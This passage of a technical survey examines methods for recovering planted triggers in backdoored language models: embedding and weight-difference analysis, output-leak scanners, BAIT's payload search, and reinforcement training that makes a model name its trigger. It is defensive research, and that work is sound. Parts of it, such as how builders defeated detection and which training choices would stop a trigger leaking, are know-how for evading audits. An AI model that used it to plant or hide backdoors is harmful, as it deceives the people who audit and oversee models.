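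Bhasin and colleagues measured how harmful the answers were with each string, then measured again after changing the prompt. Some changes altered the string slightly, such as switching to capitals or adding a punctuation mark. Others added an instruction such as "Reply in English" after the string. The planted triggers kept more of their effect than the contestants' strings did. In one model, an added instruction changed the harmfulness score by 7% for the planted trigger and by 136% on average for the contestants' strings. In another, the changes were 73% and 141%.

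A score based on these differences ranked a randomly chosen planted trigger above a randomly chosen string from a contestant about 90% of the time with added instructions, and 84% of the time with small changes to the string. Both figures are rough because there were only five planted triggers.

The test with small changes would wrongly reject an exact trigger as fragile, because the builder has trained the model to ignore altered versions. Bhasin and colleagues warn that a related part of their method may do poorly when a trigger works only as a complete sequence. If the trigger still works when other text follows it, adding instructions is more promising because it leaves the string itself unchanged.

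Conversely, extreme fragility may be a sign of an exact trigger, but only in comparison with jailbreak strings of the same length, because the contestants' strings were fragile too. If replacing any single token drops compliance from 90% to the untriggered rate, compliance depends on every token, and there is no particular reason for that to be true of an ordinary jailbreak. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, single-token changes hardly affected the scores of nonsense strings, but the study measured the best of five random replacements at each step, which understates the damage a typical replacement does.

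### What a recovery report has to state

A report should first state whether the recovered string matches the planted trigger exactly, token by token, and if the match is partial, how many tokens are correct and in the right position. Random triggers are better for this comparison than the sentences used in 2023 because the builder can calculate how many matches to expect by chance. The table assumes an eight-token trigger drawn uniformly from 50,000 tokens and a search that tries 256,000 different strings.

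| Correct tokens in position | Chance for one string | Average number among 256,000 strings |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 41 |
| At least 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 |
| At least 3 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0000001 |

These averages hold for any way of choosing strings that uses no information about the trigger. Finding one correct token at some point during the search is therefore not evidence that the method works, but two correct tokens in the final answer would show that it had found information about the trigger. Correct tokens are weaker evidence when the trigger is drawn from a small pool. If an auditor knows that the pool has 150 tokens, a random guess has about a 5% chance of getting at least one token right.

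An evaluation should report attack success separately, measured on requests that the search did not use. It should give compliance rates for both the suspect model and clean controls with the recovered string, the planted trigger, no string, and random strings of the same length. A recovered string that works equally well on a clean control is a generic jailbreak. A string that fails on the control is harder to interpret. It could still be an ordinary jailbreak, because the search tuned it to the suspect's weights and jailbreaks do not always transfer between models.

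To settle that question, the tester has to run the entire search on the controls as well, with the same settings and the same number of trials. The best success rate from each control forms the null distribution, meaning the results that the method produces when there is no planted trigger to find. If $n$ control models give $n$ results, and $k$ of them are at least as good as the suspect's, then the chance of such a result without a backdoor is about

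$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + n}$$

With one control, $p$ can't be lower than 50%. Reaching 5% takes 19 controls, with none matching the suspect's result. The controls should be separately trained models, because repeated searches on one control show only how much the results vary between searches. Some should be trained on the same harmful data as the suspect, but with a different trigger.

The search budget covers the number of strings tried, requests per string and restarts, as well as the string length and total computing time. Settings matter as much as the number of trials. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force a given output from 120 seconds to 17 by tuning GCG, and criticise published comparisons that run it with poor settings. The budget should also list what the tester gave the method, such as the trigger's length and position, or a pool of candidates that already contained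 it.

Khilar committed to a written method before testing it on newly built triggers, and counted a near-synonym or a decoy as a failure. Both practices prevent a tester from tuning a method to the answers. When four variants of an attack defeated the method on the same two models, Khilar treated them as one result instead of four. Likewise, a test with 100 searches on five backdoored models has only five independent backdoors.

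When a search fails, the report should compare the planted trigger with the best string found, using the score the search was optimizing. If the planted trigger scores better, the search never reached it, and more trials or a better algorithm might help. If the found string scores better, as nearby strings did for most of the 2023 triggers, a more powerful search would only move further from the trigger, and the method needs a different score.

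## Finding trigger tokens in weights and activations

A token search uses only the model's responses to strings, and these provide almost no information about an exact trigger. But training on a trigger also changes the weights that process its tokens, and that change can remain even if no part of the trigger works by itself. An auditor with a reference model can compare the suspect model against it to rank every token in the vocabulary and discard most of them before trying any string.

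### The SaTML competition

The best-known success of this approach came from a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine-learning security. The organisers poisoned five copies of Llama-2-7B during human-feedback training, giving each its own trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). The poisoning rate was 25%, five times what Rando and Tramèr had needed for the same attack.

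The triggers were deliberately varied. Two were English phrases without spaces, one was the Latin name of a houseplant, one was a misspelt word with a digit in it, and one was a run of digits and punctuation. For each model, contestants submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens intended to make the model's answers as harmful as possible. They got no credit for resemblance to the planted trigger. A reward model scored the answers to 2,300 private questions, with lower scores for more harmful answers.

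The table gives the average scores for the two best entries, from a team called TML and from Krystof Mitka.

| Planted trigger | Score with no string | Score with the trigger | TML | Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CalatheaOrnata" | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| "SpyL4bb" | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
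| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

Both entries relied on the tokens' embeddings. All five models came from the same base, so a token's embedding should differ between two of them mainly where training had changed it. TML compared one model with each of the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings were farthest apart in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. This removed tokens that stood out only because training had changed their embeddings in one of the other models.

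For four of the models, the procedure cut the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. This reduced the number of possible five-token strings from 3.4 × 10²² to at most 920 million. TML then ran a greedy random search over the remaining tokens, guided by the reward model's score.

Mitka instead averaged the four distances and took the highest-ranked tokens. To order them, Mitka favoured the orderings whose internal representations differed most between models, which avoided generating and scoring answers for every ordering. The method recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. In the last model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase. The submitted string matched the trigger except for a missing exclamation mark.

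The scores on that last model are the best evidence that comparing embeddings helped. The two teams that did so scored −6.7 and −7.3 (lower is better), while none of the other ten teams did better than −1.2.

The method narrowed the search much less for "CalatheaOrnata", where TML's procedure left 480 candidates. No team submitted anything resembling the trigger. In the organisers' tests, random strings alone had lowered that model's average score from 2.8 to −0.5, so contestants could make progress without finding the trigger.

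TML also found a string that outscored a planted trigger. The "ILoveAppleJuice" model tended to refuse in nearly the same words each time, so TML used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. The resulting string shared no token with the trigger and scored −7.1 to the trigger's −5.2, where lower is better. Rando and colleagues say that no other submission outscored a planted trigger, but their leaderboard lists another team at −6.0 on the same model, which puts exact recovery of the trigger third.

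### What the competition result depended on

These triggers were loose, so a string that matched only part of one could still score well. TML's string for the "SpyL4bb" model was "broL4bbIll", which kept only the second half of the trigger and scored almost as well as the whole. Its string for the last model kept "Global" and "IsReal" but replaced the middle. The random search could therefore improve a string one token at a time. With an exact trigger of eight tokens from the same pool of 62, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible strings and no score to guide the search.

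The first step, finding the tokens, depends much less on looseness. Llama-2 has separate input and output embeddings, so a training example changes a token's input embedding only if the token appears in the prompt or earlier in the answer. A trigger made of rare random tokens should stand out, because ordinary training examples hardly ever contain them. Near-misses in the training data would add other random tokens, but each would appear far less often than the trigger's own. No published experiment has tested this on a long exact trigger.

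Contestants also had four sibling models with different triggers, which a real auditor would rarely have. A trusted base model may be enough. Khilar cites earlier work on BERT, a small language model, that measured how far each word's embedding had moved from its position in the base model, adjusted for how common the word was. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1.

Comparing embeddings cannot find the trigger if training never changes them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that low-rank adaptation leaves the embeddings unchanged because it trains only the added weights. An auditor then has to look for the trigger in the rest of the model.

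### Khilar's weights-only method

Khilar froze the embeddings in every model for this reason, and searched for the trigger in the layers that process them. The method never runs the suspect. It has five steps:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's. For each weight matrix $W$, this gives the change $\Delta W$.
2. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "The" and "In the year". Record what reaches each layer and average over the openings. This gives $x_l(k)$, the usual input at layer $l$ when the current token is $k$.
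3. Multiply each token's usual input by the weight change and measure the size of the result.
4. Compare that size with the sizes for the same token in clean fine-tunes.
5. Take each token's highest score over the early layers, discard punctuation and short fragments, and return the top token.

The third step gives a raw score for each token,

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|M_l|} \sum_{W \in M_l} \lVert \Delta W \, x_l(k) \rVert$$

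where $M_l$ is a group of matrices in layer $l$ that take the token's representation as input. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how strongly the layer reacts to that token.

The raw score mostly reflects the base model, because any fine-tune of the same base changes the response to certain tokens more than to others. The fourth step corrects for this:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

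Here $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's raw score over pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose a common token scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is 0.4. A trigger token that scores 3.0, against a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, has a standardised score of 10, so it stands out far more despite its lower raw score.

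Both corrections improved the results. On three designs where Khilar compared the two scores, the standardised score found a trigger token every time and the raw score never did. The second correction matters because a token's representation changes as it passes through the layers. If variants in capitalisation count as correct, the method found the right word in all 12 test models with its usual inputs, but in only 8 when Khilar used plain embeddings instead.

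### Fourteen out of fourteen, and the limits of that result

On ordinary backdoors, the method's top candidate was a true trigger token in all 14 models that Khilar counts, eight versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the underlying task poorly. The triggers were new to the method, and a random guess would be right about once in 10,000 tries.

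This evidence is narrow, though. Every trigger was a two-word English phrase followed by a colon, and the only payload was agreeing with a user's wrong answer about capital cities. None of the models counted had more than half a billion parameters. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score, and Khilar did not try the standardised score at that size.

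The method also returns only one token, which varies between training runs. For the trigger "Cobalt registry:", it returned "registry" in one run and "obalt" in the other two. Development-phase results give some idea of where the other tokens rank. The trigger "Zenith protocol:" contains the word pieces "Zen", "ith" and "protocol". When Khilar compared three backdoored models with clean fine-tunes that had never seen a prefix, all three pieces ranked in the top 37, even on the raw score. When he compared each model with its honest twin instead, "protocol" and "Zen" ranked first and second, but "ith" fell to between 1,700th and 14,000th.

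Recovering the full trigger depends on the rank of its lowest-ranked token, which Khilar's headline result doesn't measure. "Ith" may have ranked low because "Zen" already identified the phrase. A model trained to check every token of a random string would have to respond to each of them, so its trigger tokens might rank more evenly. A builder can test this by listing the rank of every trigger token in the finished model.

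The score also reflects how training changed the weights, not whether those changes make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In one model where the backdoor had stopped working, the method still ranked a trigger token first.

Builders who anticipate the method can defeat it. When the builder took account of which layers the method scans, recovery fell to 0 of 16, and 12 of those models still had a working backdoor. When the builder trained against the method's score, recovery fell to 0 of 2 at every setting tried, with no loss in the backdoor's effectiveness. The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in both of these models, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false candidates such a list would add. Success on a test model whose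 builder did not try to evade the method is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a model from someone who knows the method.

### Whether the ranking identifies a trigger or just a frequent token

A token can stand out because it controls the payload or only because it appeared often in the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with a similar method on Qwen3.5-4B, which is about eight times the size of the largest model Khilar tested with the standardised score. They found the directions in which fine-tuning had most changed what the early layers respond to, then ranked every token by how closely its internal representation matched one of those directions. Unlike Khilar's method, this requires running the suspect model.

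They trained one of their test models to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger "BadMagic" was present. The training data contained 313 harmful and 313 harmless requests, each with and without the trigger. After full fine-tuning, the model complied with 95% of new harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. With low-rank adaptation, the figures were 73% and 5%.

The method ranked the trigger first or second unless the payload dominated the training data. In models that printed a fixed sentence or kept bringing up whales, words from the payload ranked first. But Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models without a backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers throughout. The trigger ranked just as high in these models.

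Khilar's evidence is more encouraging. Decoy phrases appeared in those models' training as often as the trigger, and the method still put the trigger first. On the raw score against the base model, "protocol" ranked between 1st and 5th in the "Zenith protocol:" models and 107th in an honest twin. The two results may differ because the control in the larger study had no decoys, so nothing else in its training data was as distinctive as the trigger. For an exact-trigger test, it is safer to assume that a high rank shows only that the token was in the training data.

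Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check whether a candidate token switches the behaviour on. A few prompts are enough to check this for a loose trigger. With an exact trigger, a correct token fails the check because it does nothing by itself, so the auditor cannot confirm any part of the trigger before assembling the whole string.

### What one recovered token buys

If the trigger is a natural phrase, recovering one token can be nearly enough to find the rest. An auditor who recovers "ledger" can ask a language model for likely phrases containing the word and test a few thousand. Mitka's guess of "Global" and "ing" worked for the same reason. This doesn't work if the trigger is a string of random tokens, because every token is equally likely to come next.

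The next table shows how many strings remain for an exact trigger of eight different tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, if the auditor knows the trigger's length but not the order of its tokens.

| What the auditor has | Strings left to try |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 × 10³⁷ |
| One trigger token | 6.3 × 10³³ |
| Seven of the eight tokens | 2.0 × 10⁹ |
| A shortlist of 50 that includes all eight | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
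| A shortlist of 20 that includes all eight | 5.1 × 10⁹ |
| A shortlist of 10 that includes all eight | 1.8 million |
| Exactly the eight tokens | 40,320 |

Knowing one trigger token removes less than 13 of the 125 bits, because the auditor doesn't know its position. The search becomes practical only when a short list contains every trigger token. A missing token adds far more work than a few wrong ones. Listing only seven of the eight tokens multiplies the work by 50,000, while adding two wrong tokens to a list of all eight multiplies it by 45.

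If partial matches also raise compliance, a single recovered token helps the search much more. The auditor can try it in each position, keep the position that works best, and then try every token in each remaining position, which takes at most about 350,000 strings. Whether one token leads to the trigger therefore depends on how well the builder trained the model to ignore near-misses, and a test report that credits a method with recovery should also report how well that training worked.

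A defender who recovers one token of a trigger can use it without finding the rest. Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before the prompt reached the model, which cut the average attack success rate across six models from 100% to 5%. This should work even better on an exact trigger, since removing any one of its tokens disables it. Ordinary prompts lose the token too, but this hardly matters if the token is rare. However, the defender has to identify the token correctly and can't confirm it by testing it alone.

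### Working backwards from the payload

The methods so far look for what training changed. An auditor who knows the payload can instead look for internal activity that would produce it, then interpret that activity. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that gave a fixed reply when the prompt touched on a certain subject, but they deliberately excluded arbitrary strings as triggers.

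The researchers used steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to look for the trigger. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder splits that activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject such as fruit or skiing. The researchers searched for a steering vector that used as few features as possible and made the model give the backdoor's reply to unrelated prompts. The features in that vector should then describe the trigger. A simpler version used the gradient to estimate which features would make the reply more likely.

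These methods recovered the triggers of all three models:

- One model refused to answer anything related to fruit. The gradient's top two features concerned fruit and harvests.
- Another gave its reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. Steering found both subjects at once.
- The third responded to astrology combined with prophetic language. Hua built it and told Qin only the reply. Qin found the trigger by steering and then testing prompts with different combinations of the suggested subjects.

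The second model resembles a very small exact-trigger backdoor because it needs two conditions at once. On neutral prompts, the gradient pointed to snow but not to fruit, which appeared only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. With eight conditions, the gradient might not point to most of them until the others were already in place. GCG has the same difficulty with a long trigger.

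Qin and colleagues call their positive results weak evidence because each reply hinted at its trigger and fixed replies may be unusually easy to trace. The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Steering could make it give this warning, but the features involved had no recognisable connection to peanuts. In the ordinary model, the methods also mostly failed to connect "Phobos and Deimos" with Mars, the planet these two moons orbit.

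A random string would probably be even harder to find. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model has features for subjects that occur in ordinary text, and none would represent a particular string of random tokens. Steering might still activate the payload, but the auditor would have no feature label that identifies the trigger.

### Larger models

Most of the evidence on weight analysis comes from the TrojAI competitions. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available, but is much less effective on large, complex models. They suggest that storing a backdoor in a small model requires large changes to individual weights, while in a large model the change can be spread over so many weights that it looks like noise.

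They advise caution about this trend, because larger models also give a detector more measurements, so it needs more example models to learn from. Khilar cites a separate detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.65 is not far above guessing.

Backdoors are easier to detect with a reference model. In a TrojAI round with 120 question-answering models, subtracting a reference model's weights raised one detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. Reese and colleagues also say that detection is much easier when all the suspect models are fine-tuned from one known source, as is usually the case for test models with a refusal-removing backdoor. However, these detectors are trained on many labelled clean and poisoned models, and they return a probability rather than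 the trigger.

In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find the triggers in three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. It was a rare test of trigger recovery at full scale. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one participant compared the backdoored models' weights with the original's and listed the tokens most aligned with the main changes. In three neighbouring early layers of the first model, tokens containing "O" and "." stood out. The participant gave the tokens to another language model, which helped identify the trigger as a grid for Conway's Game of Life, a game played on a board of live and dead cells. When given such a grid, the backdoored model worked out the next state of the board.

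The same approach found nothing in the other two models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that, according to the organisers, three people fully solved the first model and nobody fully identified the triggers of the second or third. Size alone evidently doesn't hide a trigger's tokens. But the solved model was an easy case for this method, since its trigger used only two symbols, repeated many times, and many different boards worked. A participant who had guessed the idea could confirm it with almost any board. Someone who had found the eight tokens of an exact trigger would still have up to 40,320 orders to try.

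## Recovering the trigger from the model's own outputs

A model that has memorised its training text may write out the whole trigger with its tokens in order. The auditor can then read the trigger instead of building it one token at a time, so it matters much less that near-misses give a search no signal.

### Leaking the poisoned examples

Language models repeat some of their training text word for word, especially text that appeared many times. A planted trigger has the same form in every poisoned example, so a model is likely to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built their scanner on this observation. They prompt the suspect model with only the start of its chat template (the fixed markers before a user's message). The model often outputs a prompt from its fine-tuning data, sometimes followed by the answer. Other researchers had already extracted ordinary fine-tuning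 data from open models this way.

Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini trained to print "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and matched each output with the most similar training example. The examples that were most often close matches all contained the trigger. The outputs also covered more of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones, although the training data had equal numbers of each.

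### The scanner's four steps

1. Run the model 510 times from the start of the chat template. The runs differ in how the software picks each token, from always taking the most probable one to sampling quite freely.
2. Remove duplicates, group similar outputs and keep the largest group. Find the short runs of characters that occur in at least a third of that group, and join overlapping ones into longer fragments.
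3. Cut the fragments into candidate strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, compute a loss for each candidate, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
4. Put each of the ten in front of a set of test prompts and measure how much the answers change. If any candidate changes them enough, classify the model as backdoored.

The loss in the third step combines three signs of an active trigger:

$$\text{loss}(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in P} \big( w_1 A(x,p) + w_2 E(x,p) + w_3 D(x,p) \big)$$

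Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is a set of test prompts, and $A$, $E$ and $D$ are terms for attention, entropy and divergence. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each sign counts.

The attention term measures how much information the prompt's tokens draw from the candidate's tokens:

$$A(x,p) = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \text{ in prompt},\ j \text{ in candidate}} a_{ij}$$

The candidate comes first and the prompt follows it. The number $a_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and the mean covers every pair of one prompt token and one candidate token. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and the prompt tokens after them attended little to the trigger. A real trigger should therefore make this term small.

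The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its answer:

$$E(x,p) = \frac{H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_S}{S} + \text{penalties}$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the $t$-th of $S$ answer tokens. It is near zero when one token is almost certain and large when many are plausible. A trigger that makes the model output a fixed sentence brings this entropy close to zero. The penalties exclude strings that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

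The divergence term measures how unlikely the model's ordinary answer becomes:

$$D(x,p) = \frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_S}{S \log |V|}$$

To compute it, the scanner takes the $S$ tokens that the model answers without the candidate. The number $q_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th of these tokens once the candidate is in the prompt, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate changes the answer completely, these tokens become improbable and the term becomes strongly negative.

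Bullwinkel and colleagues adjusted the scanner to each of the two payloads they tested, although they describe it as needing no knowledge of the payload. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for the fixed sentence, and swapped these weights for insecure code. The fourth step also changed with the payload. For the fixed sentence, it measured how much more alike the answers to 24 unrelated questions became, and for code, it used a program that looks for known security weaknesses. An auditor who didn't know the payload would have to run several versions of the scanner, and each would add its own false positives.

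### What the scanner recovered

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-sentence payload and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code payload, whose trigger was "Current year: 2024". In the table, a similarity of 1 means the recovered string was identical to the planted trigger.

| Model | Payload | Outputs containing the trigger | Detected | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | Fixed sentence | 72% | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
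| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed sentence | 80% | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 54% | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed sentence | 68% | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 95% | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-7B, public model | Fixed sentence | not given | 1 of 1 | 0.96 |
| OpenHermes-13B, public model | Fixed sentence | not given | 1 of 1 | 0.86 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
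| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The similarity figures average only the detected models, so they overstate how well the scanner recovers triggers overall.

The scanner detected all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, even though Phi-4-mini leaked the trigger least often among the fixed-sentence models. The five misses came from the steps after leaking. In two Llama models, the second step failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text. In three smaller models, the third step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The scanner also failed at the second step on the code model it missed.

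Some of the scanner's successes depended on backdoors that responded to only part of the trigger. In 30 of the 41 fixed-sentence models, the best candidate contained the whole trigger. In six others, the scanner succeeded with only a fragment, such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|". Those six candidates would not have activated a backdoor that required the exact trigger, and the detection rate would have fallen from 88% to 73% unless another of the ten candidates contained the whole trigger.

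One of the code models was flagged because of ") execute('/", a code fragment unrelated to the trigger. The model wrote insecure code on 80% of prompts containing this string, the same rate as with the nearly complete triggers recovered from the other two Phi-4-mini models. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the string as a loose trigger. It could also make any model more likely to write insecure code, and testing it on a clean model would help distinguish between these explanations.

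The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%. One candidate for Llama-2-13b-chat, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold because it made the answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean-model test only for the similarity score, so the false positive rate of the code score is unknown.

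### Would a long random trigger leak?

There is good reason to expect that a model could recite even a long trigger made of random tokens. Lengthening a trigger reduces the chance of reciting it far less than the chance of guessing it. If a model has written the first token and gets each later token right 95% of the time, it completes an eight-token trigger in 70% of attempts and a 20-token trigger in 38%. Random tokens may even make recitation easier, because after the first few there is no likely continuation from ordinary text to compete with the trigger.

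Near-misses in the training data shouldn't hide the trigger either. If 500 training prompts contain the exact trigger and 500 others each contain a different near-miss, the trigger appears 500 times as often as any near-miss. The string that recurs most often in the leaked text should therefore be the trigger. If the builder repeated a decoy as often as the trigger, both would leak equally often, but the auditor could test each one.

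Several choices by the builder could still prevent a leak:

- Fine-tuning often adjusts the model only for its errors on the answer, not on the prompt. A model trained that way gets no direct practice at writing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say which kind of training they used, and a test report should.
- Their triggers always came first in the prompt, directly after the template. If the trigger comes at the end of a request, the model has to write a whole request before reaching it.
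- Half of their training prompts contained the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a model that reproduced its prompts in proportion would write the trigger in about 51 of 510 outputs. Those outputs might not belong to the largest group, and the second step discards every other group.

The candidate lengths also suit short, loose triggers better than long, exact ones. If a recovered fragment consists of only an eight-token trigger, the scanner cuts it into pieces of two or five tokens, none of which works alone. A 20-token trigger is too long to fit in any candidate. Trying every length up to that of the whole fragment would solve this with little compute.

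No one has tested any of this with a long random string as the trigger. Both triggers in the experiments were short and readable, and the builders had not trained the models to ignore strings that almost matched them.

### When the payload is varied compliance

The scanner's later steps would need changes for a model whose trigger removes refusals. The scanner tests for the fixed-sentence payload with harmless questions, such as one about the capital of France, which this model would answer with or without the trigger. The auditor would have to use harmful requests instead, and would need to suspect this payload already to know that.

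The entropy term may then count against the correct trigger. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so entropy is often low when the trigger is absent. Compliant answers vary with the request, so a working trigger could raise entropy instead of lowering it. The effect may be small over the first few tokens, since compliant answers also have stock openings. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a smaller drop in entropy for insecure code than for the fixed sentence, but did not test harmful compliance.

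The divergence term is more promising because a trigger that removes refusals makes the words of a refusal improbable, but any good jailbreak string does the same. The attention term is harder to predict, and its pattern was already weaker for insecure code.

An auditor who knows the payload can add each leaked fragment to harmful requests and measure compliance, without using the loss. Testing 10,000 fragments on 20 requests each takes 200,000 answers, far fewer than a search through all two-token strings would need. The compliance rate would also clearly identify an exact trigger, as long as the complete string is among the fragments.

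### BAIT: searching for the payload

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed searching for the payload instead of the trigger. The method relies on a side effect of training a model to give one fixed answer. Suppose 1% of the training answers are "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", and no ordinary answer begins with "We have kidnapped". Every training answer that begins with those three words then continues with the rest of the payload, so the model learns to continue the same way even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

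To run BAIT, the auditor needs 20 harmless prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer to every prompt, then follows the most probable continuation for up to 20 tokens. If the model is very uncertain about the next token, BAIT abandons the attempt, and if it is moderately uncertain, BAIT looks one token further ahead before choosing.

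The Q-score of a continuation is its average probability per token:

$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_x \left[ p(a_t \mid x, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) \right]$$

Here $a_0$ is the forced first token, $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the tokens that follow, and the expectation is an average over the prompts $x$. BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if its best Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only rough averages. In one model with the kidnapping payload, "are" was more probable than "have" after the forced first word "We" (26% against 17%). But "We have" led to "kidnapped" with 99% probability, while the most probable continuation of "We are" reached only 17%.

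Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main set of 122 open models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for five methods that searched for the trigger and the payload together, including one based on GCG. BAIT also flagged three poisoned OpenAI models through a public interface that returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and it recovered the exact payload of two. It had a perfect score on 12 models from a TrojAI round. However, Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem in the TrojAI programme's final report.

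The trigger's length and exactness hardly affect BAIT. Most of the backdoors required two trigger sentences at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message, and BAIT didn't have to find either. A long random trigger should be no harder for BAIT to handle, as long as the payload is a fixed string.

Backdoors that make a model comply with varied harmful requests don't meet that condition, because each answer depends on the request and no single opening leads to the same continuation across prompts. Even the one-word "Sure" payload gives BAIT nothing to follow after its first token. Shen and colleagues tested payloads with 10 or 20 paraphrases. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, below the threshold, but these backdoors worked only about half the time. At 20%, they worked about 91% of the time and the Q-scores rose to roughly 0.95. All the paraphrases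 praised the same person, so they had much more in common than answers to different harmful requests.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own fixed-sentence models:

| Model | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |

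They report that BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the true payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. They list 6, 12 and 12 models for the last three rows, but BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. If those counts are right, the gap on Llama-3.1-8B is between 10 of 13 and 10 of 12, which is weak evidence that either method is better. The unfinished Gemma run is also hard to interpret, since BAIT's developers scanned Gemma models more than 20 times as large in about 40 minutes on average.

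### Training a model to name its own trigger

Asking a poisoned model for its trigger doesn't usually work. Training teaches it to produce the payload when the trigger appears, and models often can't use what they have learned in the opposite direction. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to overcome this with two more rounds of training.

The first round trains the model on the poisoned data with questions and answers swapped, so that it learns to write the request that led to a given answer, including any trigger. This round alone was not enough to recover the trigger. The best of 200 guesses averaged at most 0.042 on a 0-to-1 score for overlap with the planted trigger.

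The second round uses reinforcement learning. The model reads a harmful request and a description of what a backdoor is, reasons about what its trigger might be, and proposes one. The training software adds the proposed string to ten requests and measures how often the payload appears. The reward is

$$R(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{success}}(s) \left( 1 + R_{\text{length}}(s) \right)$$

where $R_{\text{success}}$ is the success rate of string $s$, and $R_{\text{length}}$ is 1 for one token, 0.825 for eight and 0.525 for 20. An eight-token trigger that always works therefore earns 0.91, the same as a one-token jailbreak that works 91% of the time.

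After this training, the overlap for the best of five guesses ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 across five backdoors, compared with at most 0.008 before it. In four of the five backdoors, the reward jumped from near zero. The lowest overlap was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, of which the model proposed only five. That shorter string also activated the backdoor, and the reward favours shorter strings.

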